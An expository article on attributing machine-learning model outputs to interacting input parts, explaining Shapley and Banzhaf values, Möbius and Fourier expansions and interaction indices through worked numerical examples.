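# Attributing Model Behavior to Interacting Parts of the Input

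## Why single-part scores hide joint effects

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of the input that led to it. For example, when a sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive", an attribution method scores how far each word pushed the result toward or away from that label. Most methods in use give each word, sentence or image patch its own score. Interaction attribution also scores pairs, triples and larger groups, because several parts together can have an effect that none of them has separately. Both approaches take most of their mathematics from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might divide it.

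### Masking and the value function

To explain a trained model's output on one input, the analyst cuts the input into n parts, such as words, sentences, whole documents or image patches. The analyst then keeps some parts, masks the rest and runs the model again. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". Keeping words 1, 2, 5 and 6 leaves "The sequel", then two mask tokens (neutral placeholders), then "the original".

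Each run must produce a single number. For a classifier, this is commonly the logit of the predicted class, the raw score before the model converts it to a probability. For generated text, the analyst can take the model's answer to the full input and measure the probability the model assigns to that same answer given the masked input. These numbers define a value function v, where v(S) is the model's numerical output when it receives only the parts in the set S. With everything masked, the output is v(∅), and with the whole input N in place, it is v(N). In game theory terms, the parts are players and v(S) is the value the group S produces by working together.

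With n parts there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so an input of 20 sentences has more than a million values of v. That is too many to read, so every method summarises them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods share this design and differ in how they remove parts, which output they track and how they summarise the results. Changing the baseline, which is what replaces a masked part, changes v and so every score computed from it. But even when v is fixed and known exactly, the summary can lose the joint effects.

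### The Shapley value

The natural measure of what part i does is its marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in output when i joins the parts in S. The trouble is that this number depends on S. A word may do nothing alone and a great deal next to another word. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, settles the matter by averaging. Put the parts in a random order, add them one at a time to the fully masked input, and record how much the output changes when i arrives. The average over all n! orders is

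$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two parts can be added in only two orders. Suppose the output is 0 with both parts masked, 2 with part 1 alone, 3 with part 2 alone and 7 with both. Part 1 adds 2 if it comes first and 7 − 3 = 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Part 2 adds 3 or 5, so its Shapley value is 4. The two scores sum to 7, the difference between the output with both parts present and the output with both masked.

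The Shapley value is the only way of assigning scores that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry requires equal scores for two parts that make equal contributions to every set. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a part that never changes the output. Linearity requires that if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Shapley needed only three axioms, as listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, because his version of efficiency also covers the dummy case.

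The Banzhaf value averages the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but gives every set S the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so it lacks the efficiency property. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats the two values as members of one family that differ only in their weights.

The axioms do not help with the choice of parts. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, start from a model with two inputs, A and B, and list a third input C that is always identical to B. They use a value function that averages the model's output over data consistent with the known inputs, so C adds no information beyond B. Yet listing C changes A's score if A's contribution depends on whether B is known, even though the model's predictions stay the same.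 With two inputs, A's score gives equal weight to what A adds on its own and what A adds once B is known. With three, the weights become one third and two thirds.

### SHAP and LIME

Two software methods made this approach common in machine learning. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the older one, LIME. LIME samples many masked versions of the input (for images, it greys out patches of similar pixels) and records the model's output on each. It then fits a linear function to these outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original and limiting how many parts can receive a score. The explanation consists of the function's coefficients, which are the scores of the individual parts.

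Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form,

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i,$$

where zᵢ is 1 if part i is kept and 0 if it is masked. This is additive attribution: one number per part, a constant, and no term for any pair. Lundberg and Lee asked that g match the model on the full input, that absent parts score zero, and that a part's score never fall when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every context. Only the Shapley values meet all three demands. Their own method, SHAP, computes Shapley values for a v(S) defined as the model's expected output given the kept parts. Since most models cannot accept an input with holes in it, the practical versions fill the holes with typical values or with draws from a data set. The uniqueness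 result holds only after someone has fixed v, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the axioms leave that choice open.

The best-known algorithm in the package, Kernel SHAP, is also a regression on masked inputs. It replaces LIME's heuristic weights with

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

which is infinite for the empty set and the full set. The fitted function therefore has to agree with the model exactly at those two points, and it spreads its errors over everything in between. The solution is the Shapley values. So a Shapley explanation is also the best additive approximation to v under a particular weighting, and "best" is compatible with a poor fit. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had already warned that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear near the input, and they proposed measuring the fit and showing it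 to the user.

### Different games with the same scores

A question-answering model reads a text with two supporting sentences. In game A, the first sentence names the town where a scientist was born, the second says which country the town is in, and the question asks for the country. The model produces the answer only when it has both sentences, so v is 1 for the pair and 0 otherwise. In game B, the two sentences are separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, and each adds 0.5 to the output whether or not the other is present.

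In game A, each sentence contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, for an average of 0.5. In game B, each contributes 0.5 in either order. Both sentences therefore have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both games. Their Banzhaf values are also 0.5, because the two methods use the same weights when there are only two parts. But the difference between the games matters to anyone editing the text, since deleting one sentence lowers the output to 0 in game A and only to 0.5 in game B.

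A fourth number separates the games. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write the joint effect of two parts as the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. With no other parts present this is

$$I=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

The joint term I equals 1 in game A and 0 in game B. The Shapley value of part 1 is v({1}) − v(∅) + I/2, which is the part's effect alone plus half of the joint term. These two quantities cannot be separated from the score alone.

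The scores in game A at least have a plausible sign, but *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the sign misleads too. A sentiment model reads a positive review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" correctly turns the model's score from positive to negative, yet methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, these two words are the only parts and the rest of the sentence stays in place. The model's score v is 0 with neither word, −1 with either word alone and +1 with both. Then "never" adds −1 if it comes first and 1 − (−1) = 2 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, +0.5, and so is that of "fails", although each word alone lowers the score. The joint term is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3.

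| Game | Neither part | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both sentences needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| B: independent evidence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| "never fails" | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 |

The additive function with these scores predicts 0.5 for either part alone. This prediction is correct in game B, wrong by 0.5 in game A, and wrong by 1.5 for "never fails".

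The Shapley value divides the credit correctly here. The phrase moved the output from 0 to 1, and neither word could have done that without the other, so an equal split is fair. But it is a mistake to read +0.5 for "never" as meaning that the word makes the review more positive, and people tend to read a coloured highlight over a word this way.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) shows the same ambiguity in ordinary numerical models. For independent inputs that average zero, the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both output 3 at the point (1, 1, 1), and each input gets a Shapley value of 1 in both. But in the second function, a small increase in x₂ changes the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁. The paper's more troubling example is an invented admissions rule that admits applicants when g + d − 2dg is above zero, where g is −1 for men and 1 for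 everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department gets 2 and is admitted. Yet the rejected applicant's SHAP scores for gender and department are both zero, because each input raises the expected result by 1 when it comes first and lowers it by 1 when it comes second. An auditor who looked only at those scores would conclude that gender played no part.

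### Whether more single-part scores would help

One fix is to report several single-part scores side by side. Adding "never" to an empty context has an effect of −1, while removing it from the full phrase causes a loss of 2, so its contribution there is +2. The difference between these contributions reveals a joint effect, and with two parts it is exactly the joint term of 3.

This works only for very small inputs. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) considers every score that averages a part's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of S. These scores include the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and both of the simple scores just used for "never". Fried proves that all of them together determine only the total, for each part and each group size, of the joint effects that include that part, so they don't show which other parts are involved. Those totals are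 enough to reconstruct v for inputs with up to three parts, but not for larger ones.

Fried's smallest example has four parts, a, b, c and d. The pairs a–b and c–d each have a joint effect of +1, the pairs a–c and b–d each have −1, and there are no other effects. Given only a and b, the model outputs 1, and given only a and c, it outputs −1. Every part belongs to one positive and one negative pair, so every score in the family is zero for every part. As the number of parts grows, the scores quickly leave more of the value function undetermined. The whole family gives n² − n + 1 independent numbers about a value function that has 2ⁿ − 1 once v(∅) is set to zero. That is 13 out of 15 for four parts and 91 out of 1,023 for ten.

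Counting dimensions does not tell us how much single scores lose in practice, because a real value function might lie mostly in the part they can capture. Fried measured this for classical applications of the Shapley value, including airport landing fees and the division of a bankrupt estate, and found visibility of 0.90 to 1.00 on a scale where a random game scores 0.089. He thinks the method earned its reputation on unusually favourable problems, and he expects it to do worse in some other areas, including feature attribution. Thies and colleagues give an example from models that rate how well a caption matches an image, where single-part scores do not capture the interactions between image patches and words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, however, reported that linear explanations worked quite well for several of the models they tried. We therefore have to measure how far a given language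 or vision model departs from additivity.

If single-part scores are not enough, we need a way to score groups. The formula for I covers two parts with nothing else present, but a real sentence has dozens of parts, and the joint effect of any two can change depending on which others are present. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar point out that the four Shapley axioms no longer determine a unique scoring rule when extended to groups, so several competing rules exist.

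Different mechanisms can produce the same group score. A model could produce the +3 for "never fails" through composition, building the phrase's meaning from its words, or by having memorised it as a stock phrase. Similarly, the joint term in game A could come from multi-step reasoning from town to country or from recognising a familiar pair of sentences. Models using these two methods could have identical value functions, and every score computed from v would then be identical too.

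## What counts as an interaction

The joint term I measures a pair's joint effect with no other parts of the input present. That effect can change when other parts are present, so a definition of interaction must specify which sets of other parts, or contexts, to leave in place. An analyst can mask all the other parts, keep them all, or average the effect over all contexts. Each choice gives a different sum of terms for the same value function, and so a different count of its interactions.

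### The discrete derivative

For a single part i in a context T, the discrete derivative is the marginal contribution v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). For a pair, it is the amount by which i's marginal contribution changes when j joins the context:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=\bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

With T empty, this is the joint term I. Repeating the step gives larger groups: the discrete derivative of three parts is that of two of them with the third kept, minus that of the same two with the third masked. Tsai and colleagues state the general formula for a group S and a context T that shares no parts with it:

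$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

This is an inclusion-exclusion sum over all 2^|S| subsets L of the group. For parts a, b and c with nothing else present, it is v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅). Subtracting the three pairs removes each part's own effect twice, but v(abc) contains it only once, so the formula adds the single parts back. The last term corrects the count of v(∅) in the same way.

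Changing the context can reverse the sign of a joint effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of the parts a, b and c are present and 0 otherwise. With c masked, the model outputs 1 if exactly one of a and b is present and 0 if both or neither are, so the joint effect of a and b is −2. With c kept, these outputs are swapped and the joint effect is +2.

### Möbius coefficients and AND terms

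The Möbius coefficient of a group is its discrete derivative with everything outside the group masked:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. These coefficients add up to the value function exactly:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T).$$

Substituting the definition of m into the right-hand side shows why. Each output v(L) then appears once for every set T that contains L and lies within S, with alternating signs. These terms cancel unless L is S, so only v(S) remains.

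A coefficient m(T) enters this sum only if every part of T is present, so it is the weight of an AND term. With zᵢ equal to 1 for a kept part and 0 for a masked one, the same equation reads

$$v(z)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}m(T)\prod_{i\in T}z_i.$$

The additive function g that LIME and SHAP fit is this formula cut off after the single parts.

In the simplified "never fails" game, the coefficients are −1 for "never", −1 for "fails" and +3 for the pair. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) computes coefficients for the whole sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", using a version of the language model BERT trained to classify film reviews. The individual coefficients for "never" and "fails" are both strongly negative, and the coefficient for the pair is strongly positive. All the coefficients sum to the model's score of +0.98. Masking "never" removes every term that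 contains it and lowers the score to −0.96, so those terms sum to +1.94.

The Shapley value divides each coefficient m(S) equally among the members of S, while the Banzhaf value gives each member m(S)/2^(|S|−1). The two rules agree for pairs. For a group of three, the Shapley value gives each part a third of m(S), but the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter and leaves the last quarter unassigned, which is why Banzhaf values do not always sum to v(N) − v(∅).

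*Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng et al., 2023) interprets the AND terms as concepts that a network has learned. In its example, a face concept consists of eyes, nose and mouth, and masking any one of them removes the concept's entire effect on the output. The fact that the expansion is exact doesn't support this interpretation, because it is exact for every value function, even a table of random numbers. To support it, experiments would have to show that a few terms account for nearly all of the network's output.

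### Fourier coefficients and parity terms

The Fourier expansion replaces AND with parity. For a group T, the parity function is +1 if an even number of its parts are present and −1 if the number is odd. This is the exclusive or, XOR, written with ±1 instead of 0 and 1. As Butler and colleagues write it, the expansion and its coefficients are

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S).$$

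F(∅) is the average output over all 2ⁿ maskings. For every nonempty set of parts T, F(T) compares the outputs when an even number of T's parts are present with the outputs when an odd number are present, using all 2ⁿ outputs.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derived the exact links between the two sets of coefficients:

$$F(S)=(-1)^{|S|}\sum_{K\supseteq S}\frac{m(K)}{2^{|K|}},\qquad m(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T).$$

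They also showed that F(S) equals (−1/2)^|S| times the group's discrete derivative, averaged over all contexts. A pair's Fourier coefficient is therefore a quarter of its average joint effect, and a single part's coefficient is −1/2 times its Banzhaf value.

Parity functions are orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different ones averages to zero over all maskings. As a result, the squared Fourier coefficients, leaving out F(∅), add up to the variance of the output over random maskings, and each group has its own share. AND terms are not orthogonal, because they overlap. Whenever a and b are both present, the term for a and the term for the pair both equal 1, so their contributions to the variance cannot be separated. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this overlap coherence in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* and explain that it rules out the standard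 methods for recovering a few large coefficients from a limited number of outputs.

Geneticists use the same two expansions for mutations, where the unmutated "wild-type" protein corresponds to the fully masked input. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) compares the Möbius version to a Taylor expansion, which describes a function around one point, and the background-averaged version to a Fourier expansion, which describes a function across its whole range.

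### AND, OR and XOR in the two expansions

Three small functions of a, b and c show how much the descriptions can differ. AND outputs 1 only when all three parts are present, OR outputs 1 when at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 when an odd number are.

To convert Möbius terms to Fourier terms, let xᵢ be +1 for a masked part and −1 for a kept one, so that zᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)/2. AND is z_a z_b z_c, a single Möbius term. In the new variables it becomes (1 − x_a)(1 − x_b)(1 − x_c)/8, which expands to eight Fourier terms of equal size. OR is 1 − (1 − z_a)(1 − z_b)(1 − z_c), which expands to seven Möbius terms. XOR is (1 − x_a x_b x_c)/2, which has one Fourier term besides the constant but seven Möbius terms.

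| Function | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| AND of three | 1 for the triple | −1/8 for each part, 1/8 for each pair, −1/8 for the triple |
| OR of three | 1 for each part, −1 for each pair, 1 for the triple | −1/8 for each part, pair and triple |
| XOR of three | 1 for each part, −2 for each pair, 4 for the triple | −1/2 for the triple |

The gap widens quickly as the number of parts grows. Erginbas and colleagues note that an AND of d parts needs all 2ᵈ Fourier coefficients. Conversely, an XOR of ten parts has 1,023 non-zero Möbius coefficients, the largest with magnitude 512, even though the function outputs only 0 or 1.

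OR of three looks complicated in both columns but is a single term in a third expansion, which is built from OR terms. Butler and colleagues give a formula for the weights of these terms. Apart from a sign, each weight is the group's discrete derivative with everything else kept. The three expansions therefore match the three choices of context. The weights of AND terms are computed with everything else masked, those of OR terms with everything else kept, and those of parity terms by averaging over all contexts. Some later methods mix AND and OR terms and learn how to divide the output between them.

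So the number of interactions a model has on a given input is undefined until the analyst picks an expansion. The highest order with a non-zero coefficient is the same for Möbius and Fourier, but the weight on lower orders can be distributed quite differently. In game A, where the model needs both sentences to name the country, the only Möbius term is the pair, so the game looks like pure interaction. Its Fourier coefficients are −1/4 for each sentence and 1/4 for the pair, so two thirds of the variance over random maskings belongs to the single sentences, and both descriptions are correct. Small low-order terms also don't show that the high-order ones are small, as Poelwijk and colleagues point out for mutations. For example, AND of three variables has no single or pair terms in the Möbius expansion, and XOR of three has none in the Fourier expansion.

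Protein researchers have disagreed over this. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 data sets of mutated proteins using averaged, Fourier-type effects and a simple curve to account for the limited range of the measurements. Single effects explained a median of 91% of the variance, and adding pairs raised this to 96%. They concluded that proteins are much simpler than earlier studies had suggested. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, objected that many of the earlier studies had fitted equivalent functions and that the apparent simplicity came largely from how Park and colleagues interpreted the coefficients. They illustrated this with an AND of two mutations, which has one term of size 1 in the first coding and four terms of size 1/4 in the second.

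### Noise in the two expansions

A language model usually gives the same output when run twice on the same masked input, so noise here mostly means the many small effects that a short list of interactions leaves out. Suppose each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ. A Möbius coefficient of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so its error has standard deviation 2^(k/2)σ, which grows with the order. A Fourier coefficient averages all 2ⁿ outputs with plus or minus signs, so its error has standard deviation σ/2^(n/2) at every order. With ten parts and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.57 for a Möbius coefficient of order five and about 0.003 for a Fourier coefficient.

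That comparison overstates the advantage of the Fourier coefficients, because they are also on a smaller scale. Multiplying a Fourier coefficient by 2⁵ turns it into an average discrete derivative and raises its error to 0.1. That is still between five and six times smaller than 0.57. The remaining advantage comes from averaging over the 2^(n−k) contexts of the other parts. It disappears for the group of all n parts, which has only one context.

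In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues report that the search algorithm from *Learning to Understand* fails on real models because the overlapping Möbius terms amplify noise, so they switched to the Fourier expansion. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated proteins. Errors in effects measured from a single reference sequence grew sharply with interaction order, while averaged effects stayed more precise than the individual measurements.

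Dupic and colleagues blame the use of subtraction to compute the AND terms, not the terms themselves. They simulated proteins with 12 mutable sites and effects up to order three, added noise, and fitted functions up to a fixed order by least squares. The fits with 0/1 and ±1 coding gave identical predictions at every noise level, while computing the terms by subtraction gave much worse predictions. But Poelwijk and colleagues show that a regression that includes every order is equivalent to subtraction, so the gain must come from leaving out the higher orders.

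Least squares improves the predictions of an AND expansion, but it can make the coefficients misleading. A least-squares fit to the AND of three parts, using only single and pair terms, gives each pair a coefficient of 0.5 and each single part −0.25, although all six true Möbius coefficients are zero. Park and colleagues argue more generally that the estimates are not the reference-based effects they appear to be unless the fitted function includes every non-zero term.

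Ren and colleagues consider noise that enters earlier, in the network's input and first layers. They prove that high-order AND terms are more sensitive to this noise than low-order ones, and argue that networks with random weights therefore learn fewer high-order terms. Some of that sensitivity may arise simply because a high-order coefficient is calculated from more outputs.

### What the sign means

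For a pair, the discrete derivative is positive when each part adds more in the presence of the other (synergy) and negative when each adds less (redundancy). If two sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one of them, the output is 0 with neither sentence and 1 with either or both, so the interaction is −1. Butler and colleagues found both kinds of interaction among training images. They treated each image as a part and a trained classifier's margin on a test image as the output. Near-duplicates were redundant, while some images from different classes were synergistic because together they shaped a decision boundary that neither could shape alone.

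Reading a positive interaction as cooperation and a negative one as redundancy assumes that the parts raise the output. If two words each lower a sentiment score from 0 to −1, and the score is still −1 with both, the words are redundant, yet their interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. Explaining the score for "negative" instead of "positive" would reverse the interaction's sign. The interaction of +3 for "never fails" is also more than cooperation, since each word changes the other's effect from negative to positive.

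For groups of more than two parts, the sign of a single coefficient is a poor guide to synergy. In an OR of three parts, the parts are fully redundant, but the Möbius coefficient of the triple is +1 because it corrects for the three pair terms of −1. With the Fourier convention used here, a coefficient of odd order also has the opposite sign to the average effect it measures, so a part that raises the output on average has a negative coefficient.

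### The uniqueness theorem for synergy functions

If several expansions describe the same function exactly, it helps to have a reason to prefer one. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a theorem that singles out the Möbius coefficients. Let F be a model whose inputs can take any value within a range, such as the brightness of a pixel. Let x be the input to explain and x′ a baseline that stands for absence. Let x_S be the input that takes the parts in S from x and the rest from x′, so that v(S) = F(x_S). An interaction method assigns a score I_S(F) to every group S. The theorem has four premises.

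1. **Completeness.** The scores of all non-empty groups sum to F(x) − F(x′). This is efficiency under another name.
2. **Null feature.** If F does not depend on a part at all, every group containing that part scores zero.
3. **Linearity of zero-valued functions.** If a group scores zero on a function G, then adding G to F leaves the group's score on F unchanged. This is weaker than the usual linearity axiom, which covers every weighted sum.
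4. **Baseline test.** If F stays constant however the parts in S vary while all others sit at baseline, then S scores zero.

Only one method satisfies all four. The proof begins with F_S, the version of F in which every part outside S is fixed at its baseline. The difference F − F_S is zero whenever the parts outside S are at baseline, so by the baseline test S scores zero on it. By the third premise, S therefore has the same score on F as on F_S, which does not depend on the parts outside S.

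The rest is induction on the size of the group. For a single part i, the function F_{i} depends on nothing else, so the null-feature premise gives every other non-empty group zero, and completeness gives i the whole change from baseline. For a larger group, the smaller groups inside it already have their scores, and completeness assigns the remainder to the group itself. That remainder is the Möbius coefficient:

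$$\phi_S(F)(x)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(x_T).$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call φ_S, as a function of x, a synergy function, though its value can be negative. For example, take F = a + b·x₁² + c·sin x₂ + d·x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero. The synergy function of the empty set is a, that of x₁ is b·x₁², that of x₂ is c·sin x₂, and that of the pair is d·x₁x₂². Each synergy function depends on exactly the inputs in its group and is zero when any of them is at baseline. Every F has only one decomposition into functions of this kind.

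Harsanyi's dividends and earlier uniqueness results concerned functions of sets, where each part is either in or out. The continuous version is stronger because it covers methods that can use gradients or values between x′ and x. Its premises rule out any such method whose scores differ from those determined by the 2ⁿ combinations of input and baseline values.

However, the AND reading is already built into the baseline test. Under this test, a group that has no effect when everything else is absent has no interaction, and an AND term is one that needs nothing outside its own group. Parity terms fail the test. For example, in an AND of three parts, part a has no effect alone, yet its Fourier coefficient is −1/8.

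Reversing the premise shows this dependence. The reversed premise requires S to score zero if it has no effect while every other part keeps its value in x. With the other three premises unchanged, the same proof works with the input and the baseline exchanged. It again leaves exactly one method, but the scores are now the weights of the OR terms. For OR of three parts, the original premise gives seven interactions, while the reversed premise gives only one, among all three parts.

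Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the baseline test on the grounds that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They argue that if the parts of S do nothing when the rest of the input is absent, those parts do not interact "in and of themselves". They accept that this argument fails for a model with no baseline that represents absence. But even with a good baseline, the test measures only what the parts do by themselves. In a review of 100 words, the Möbius coefficient of "never" and "fails" comes from four runs in which the model sees at most two words. An editor who wants to know what the phrase does in the review needs runs with the other 98 words in place, and the theorem does not show that the two results will agree.

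## The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Two parts can be synergistic in one context and redundant in another, so the empty context and the full one may both be atypical. For example, a hypothetical prompt might ask whether a woman qualifies for a benefit and contain three sentences that the analyst can mask. The sentences are (a) she is over 65, (b) she lives alone, and (c) applicants must meet both conditions. With c masked, the model answers yes if at least one of a and b is present, so their joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. With c kept, it answers yes only if both are present, so their joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

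The Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Banzhaf interaction index (BII) avoid choosing one context by averaging the discrete derivative over all of them.

### Weighted averages over contexts

Both indices have the form

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}p(|S|,|T|)\,\Delta_S v(T),$$

where the weight p depends only on how many parts the group S and the context T contain. According to Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, every index that satisfies the group versions of the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms has this form, and they call it a cardinal interaction index. If the weights over all contexts of a group add up to 1, the index is also cardinal-probabilistic. The Möbius coefficient belongs to this class too, with all its weight on the empty context. The weights for the two indices are

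$$p_{\mathrm{SII}}=\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!},\qquad p_{\mathrm{BII}}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}.$$

Suppose the group is treated as a single block and placed in a random order with the remaining parts. The SII weight of T is the probability that exactly the members of T come before the block, which makes every context size equally likely. The BII weights all contexts equally, as if a fair coin toss decided whether each part outside the group is kept.

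The SII and BII weight contexts very differently in long inputs. For two words in a 100-word review, the SII gives the empty context and the full context a weight of 1/99 each, while the BII gives each 1/2⁹⁸. Contexts of 39 to 59 words get about 97% of the BII's weight but only 21% of the SII's, so the BII mostly describes reviews with about half their words missing.

The two indices can have opposite signs. Suppose an input has four parts, and one pair has a joint effect of +2 when the other two parts are both masked or both kept, and −3 when only one of them is kept. The SII weights are 1/3 for the empty and full contexts and 1/6 for the other two, which gives 4/3 − 1 = +1/3. The BII is (2 + 2 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1/2.

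The BII equals the Fourier coefficient F(S) up to a factor of (−2)^|S|. The SII has no such simple relation to a single Fourier coefficient, because its weights vary with the size of the context.

### The recursive axiom

These averages predate their use in machine learning. Guillermo Owen defined one for pairs of players in 1972, and Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda proposed it again in 1993 for pairs of criteria in decision-making. Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups in 1997, and he and Marc Roubens published the first axioms for it in 1999, according to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018).

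Grabisch and Roubens proved that the SII is the only index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a further "recursive" axiom while giving single parts their Shapley values. If single parts get their Banzhaf values instead, the same axioms yield the BII.

The recursive axiom uses two smaller games, one in which a member j of the group is always present and one in which j is always absent. The group's score must equal the remaining members' score in the first game minus their score in the second. For a pair i and j, this is how much i's Shapley value rises when j is always present in the input instead of always masked.

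With one other part k, the calculation is short. If j is always present, i's Shapley value is the average of v(ij) − v(j) and v(ijk) − v(jk). If j is always absent, it is the average of v(i) − v(∅) and v(ik) − v(k). The difference is

$$\tfrac12\Delta_{ij}v(\varnothing)+\tfrac12\Delta_{ij}v(\{k\}),$$

which is the SII for a pair among three parts.

The same step leads from pairs to triples and larger groups, so the single-part scores determine all the others. Tsai and colleagues object to the axiom for this reason. They consider it less natural than Shapley's own axioms because it only guarantees uniqueness, possibly at the expense of other properties. One such property is efficiency. The single-part scores in the SII already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so adding the group scores generally makes the sum too high or too low, a problem that other indices correct.

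Grabisch and Roubens also gave an equivalent axiom that makes the index easier to defend. For a pair, it takes the Shapley value of the two parts merged into one and subtracts each part's Shapley value in the game without the other. In game A, where the model needs both sentences to name the country, the merged sentence scores 1 and each sentence scores 0 without the other, so the pair scores 1. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) interprets a positive score to mean that the pair matters more as a whole than its members do separately.

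Katsushige Fujimoto, Ivan Kojadinovic and Jean-Luc Marichal gave axioms for the whole cardinal-probabilistic class in 2006. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) presents a way to single out the SII and BII without recursion. It uses partnerships, which are groups that have no effect until all their members are present. A partnership must get the same score as it would if it were a single part. Adding efficiency for the single-part scores then gives the SII. Adding 2-efficiency instead gives the BII. Under 2-efficiency, the scores of two single parts sum to the score of the part made by merging them.

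### How an AND term spreads to smaller groups

In terms of Möbius coefficients, the two indices are

$$\mathrm{SII}(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1},\qquad \mathrm{BII}(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

An AND term over T affects the discrete derivative of S only in contexts that contain all the other |T| − |S| members of T. In a random order, the chance that they all come before the block S is 1/(|T| − |S| + 1), because the block is as likely to come last as any of them. If a fair coin toss decides whether each member is present, the chance that all of them are present is 1/2^(|T|−|S|).

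A single AND term therefore gives a nonzero index to every smaller group it contains. Suppose a model gives an answer only if five particular sentences are all present, so that its value function is one AND term of weight 1. Each of the ten pairs then has an SII of 1/4 and a BII of 1/8, and each of the ten triples has an SII of 1/3 and a BII of 1/4. An analyst who computed only the pairs would find ten equal interactions and could mistake them for ten separate two-sentence effects, even though no pair has any effect without the other three sentences.

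### When the contexts cancel

In the benefit example, sentences a and b have a joint effect of −1 without the rule (c) and +1 with it. Both indices average these to (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The other two pairs also score zero. For example, a and c have a joint effect of −1 with b masked, because the rule cancels the effect of a, and +1 with b kept.

| Group | Effect with the third sentence masked | Effect with it kept | SII and BII |
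|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| a and c | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| b and c | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 2/3 for a, 2/3 for b and −1/3 for c. An explanation that stops at pairs would thus look additive, although the model's use of each fact depends entirely on the rule. Adding the scores for a and c gives a predicted output of 1/3 for the two together, but the true output is 0.

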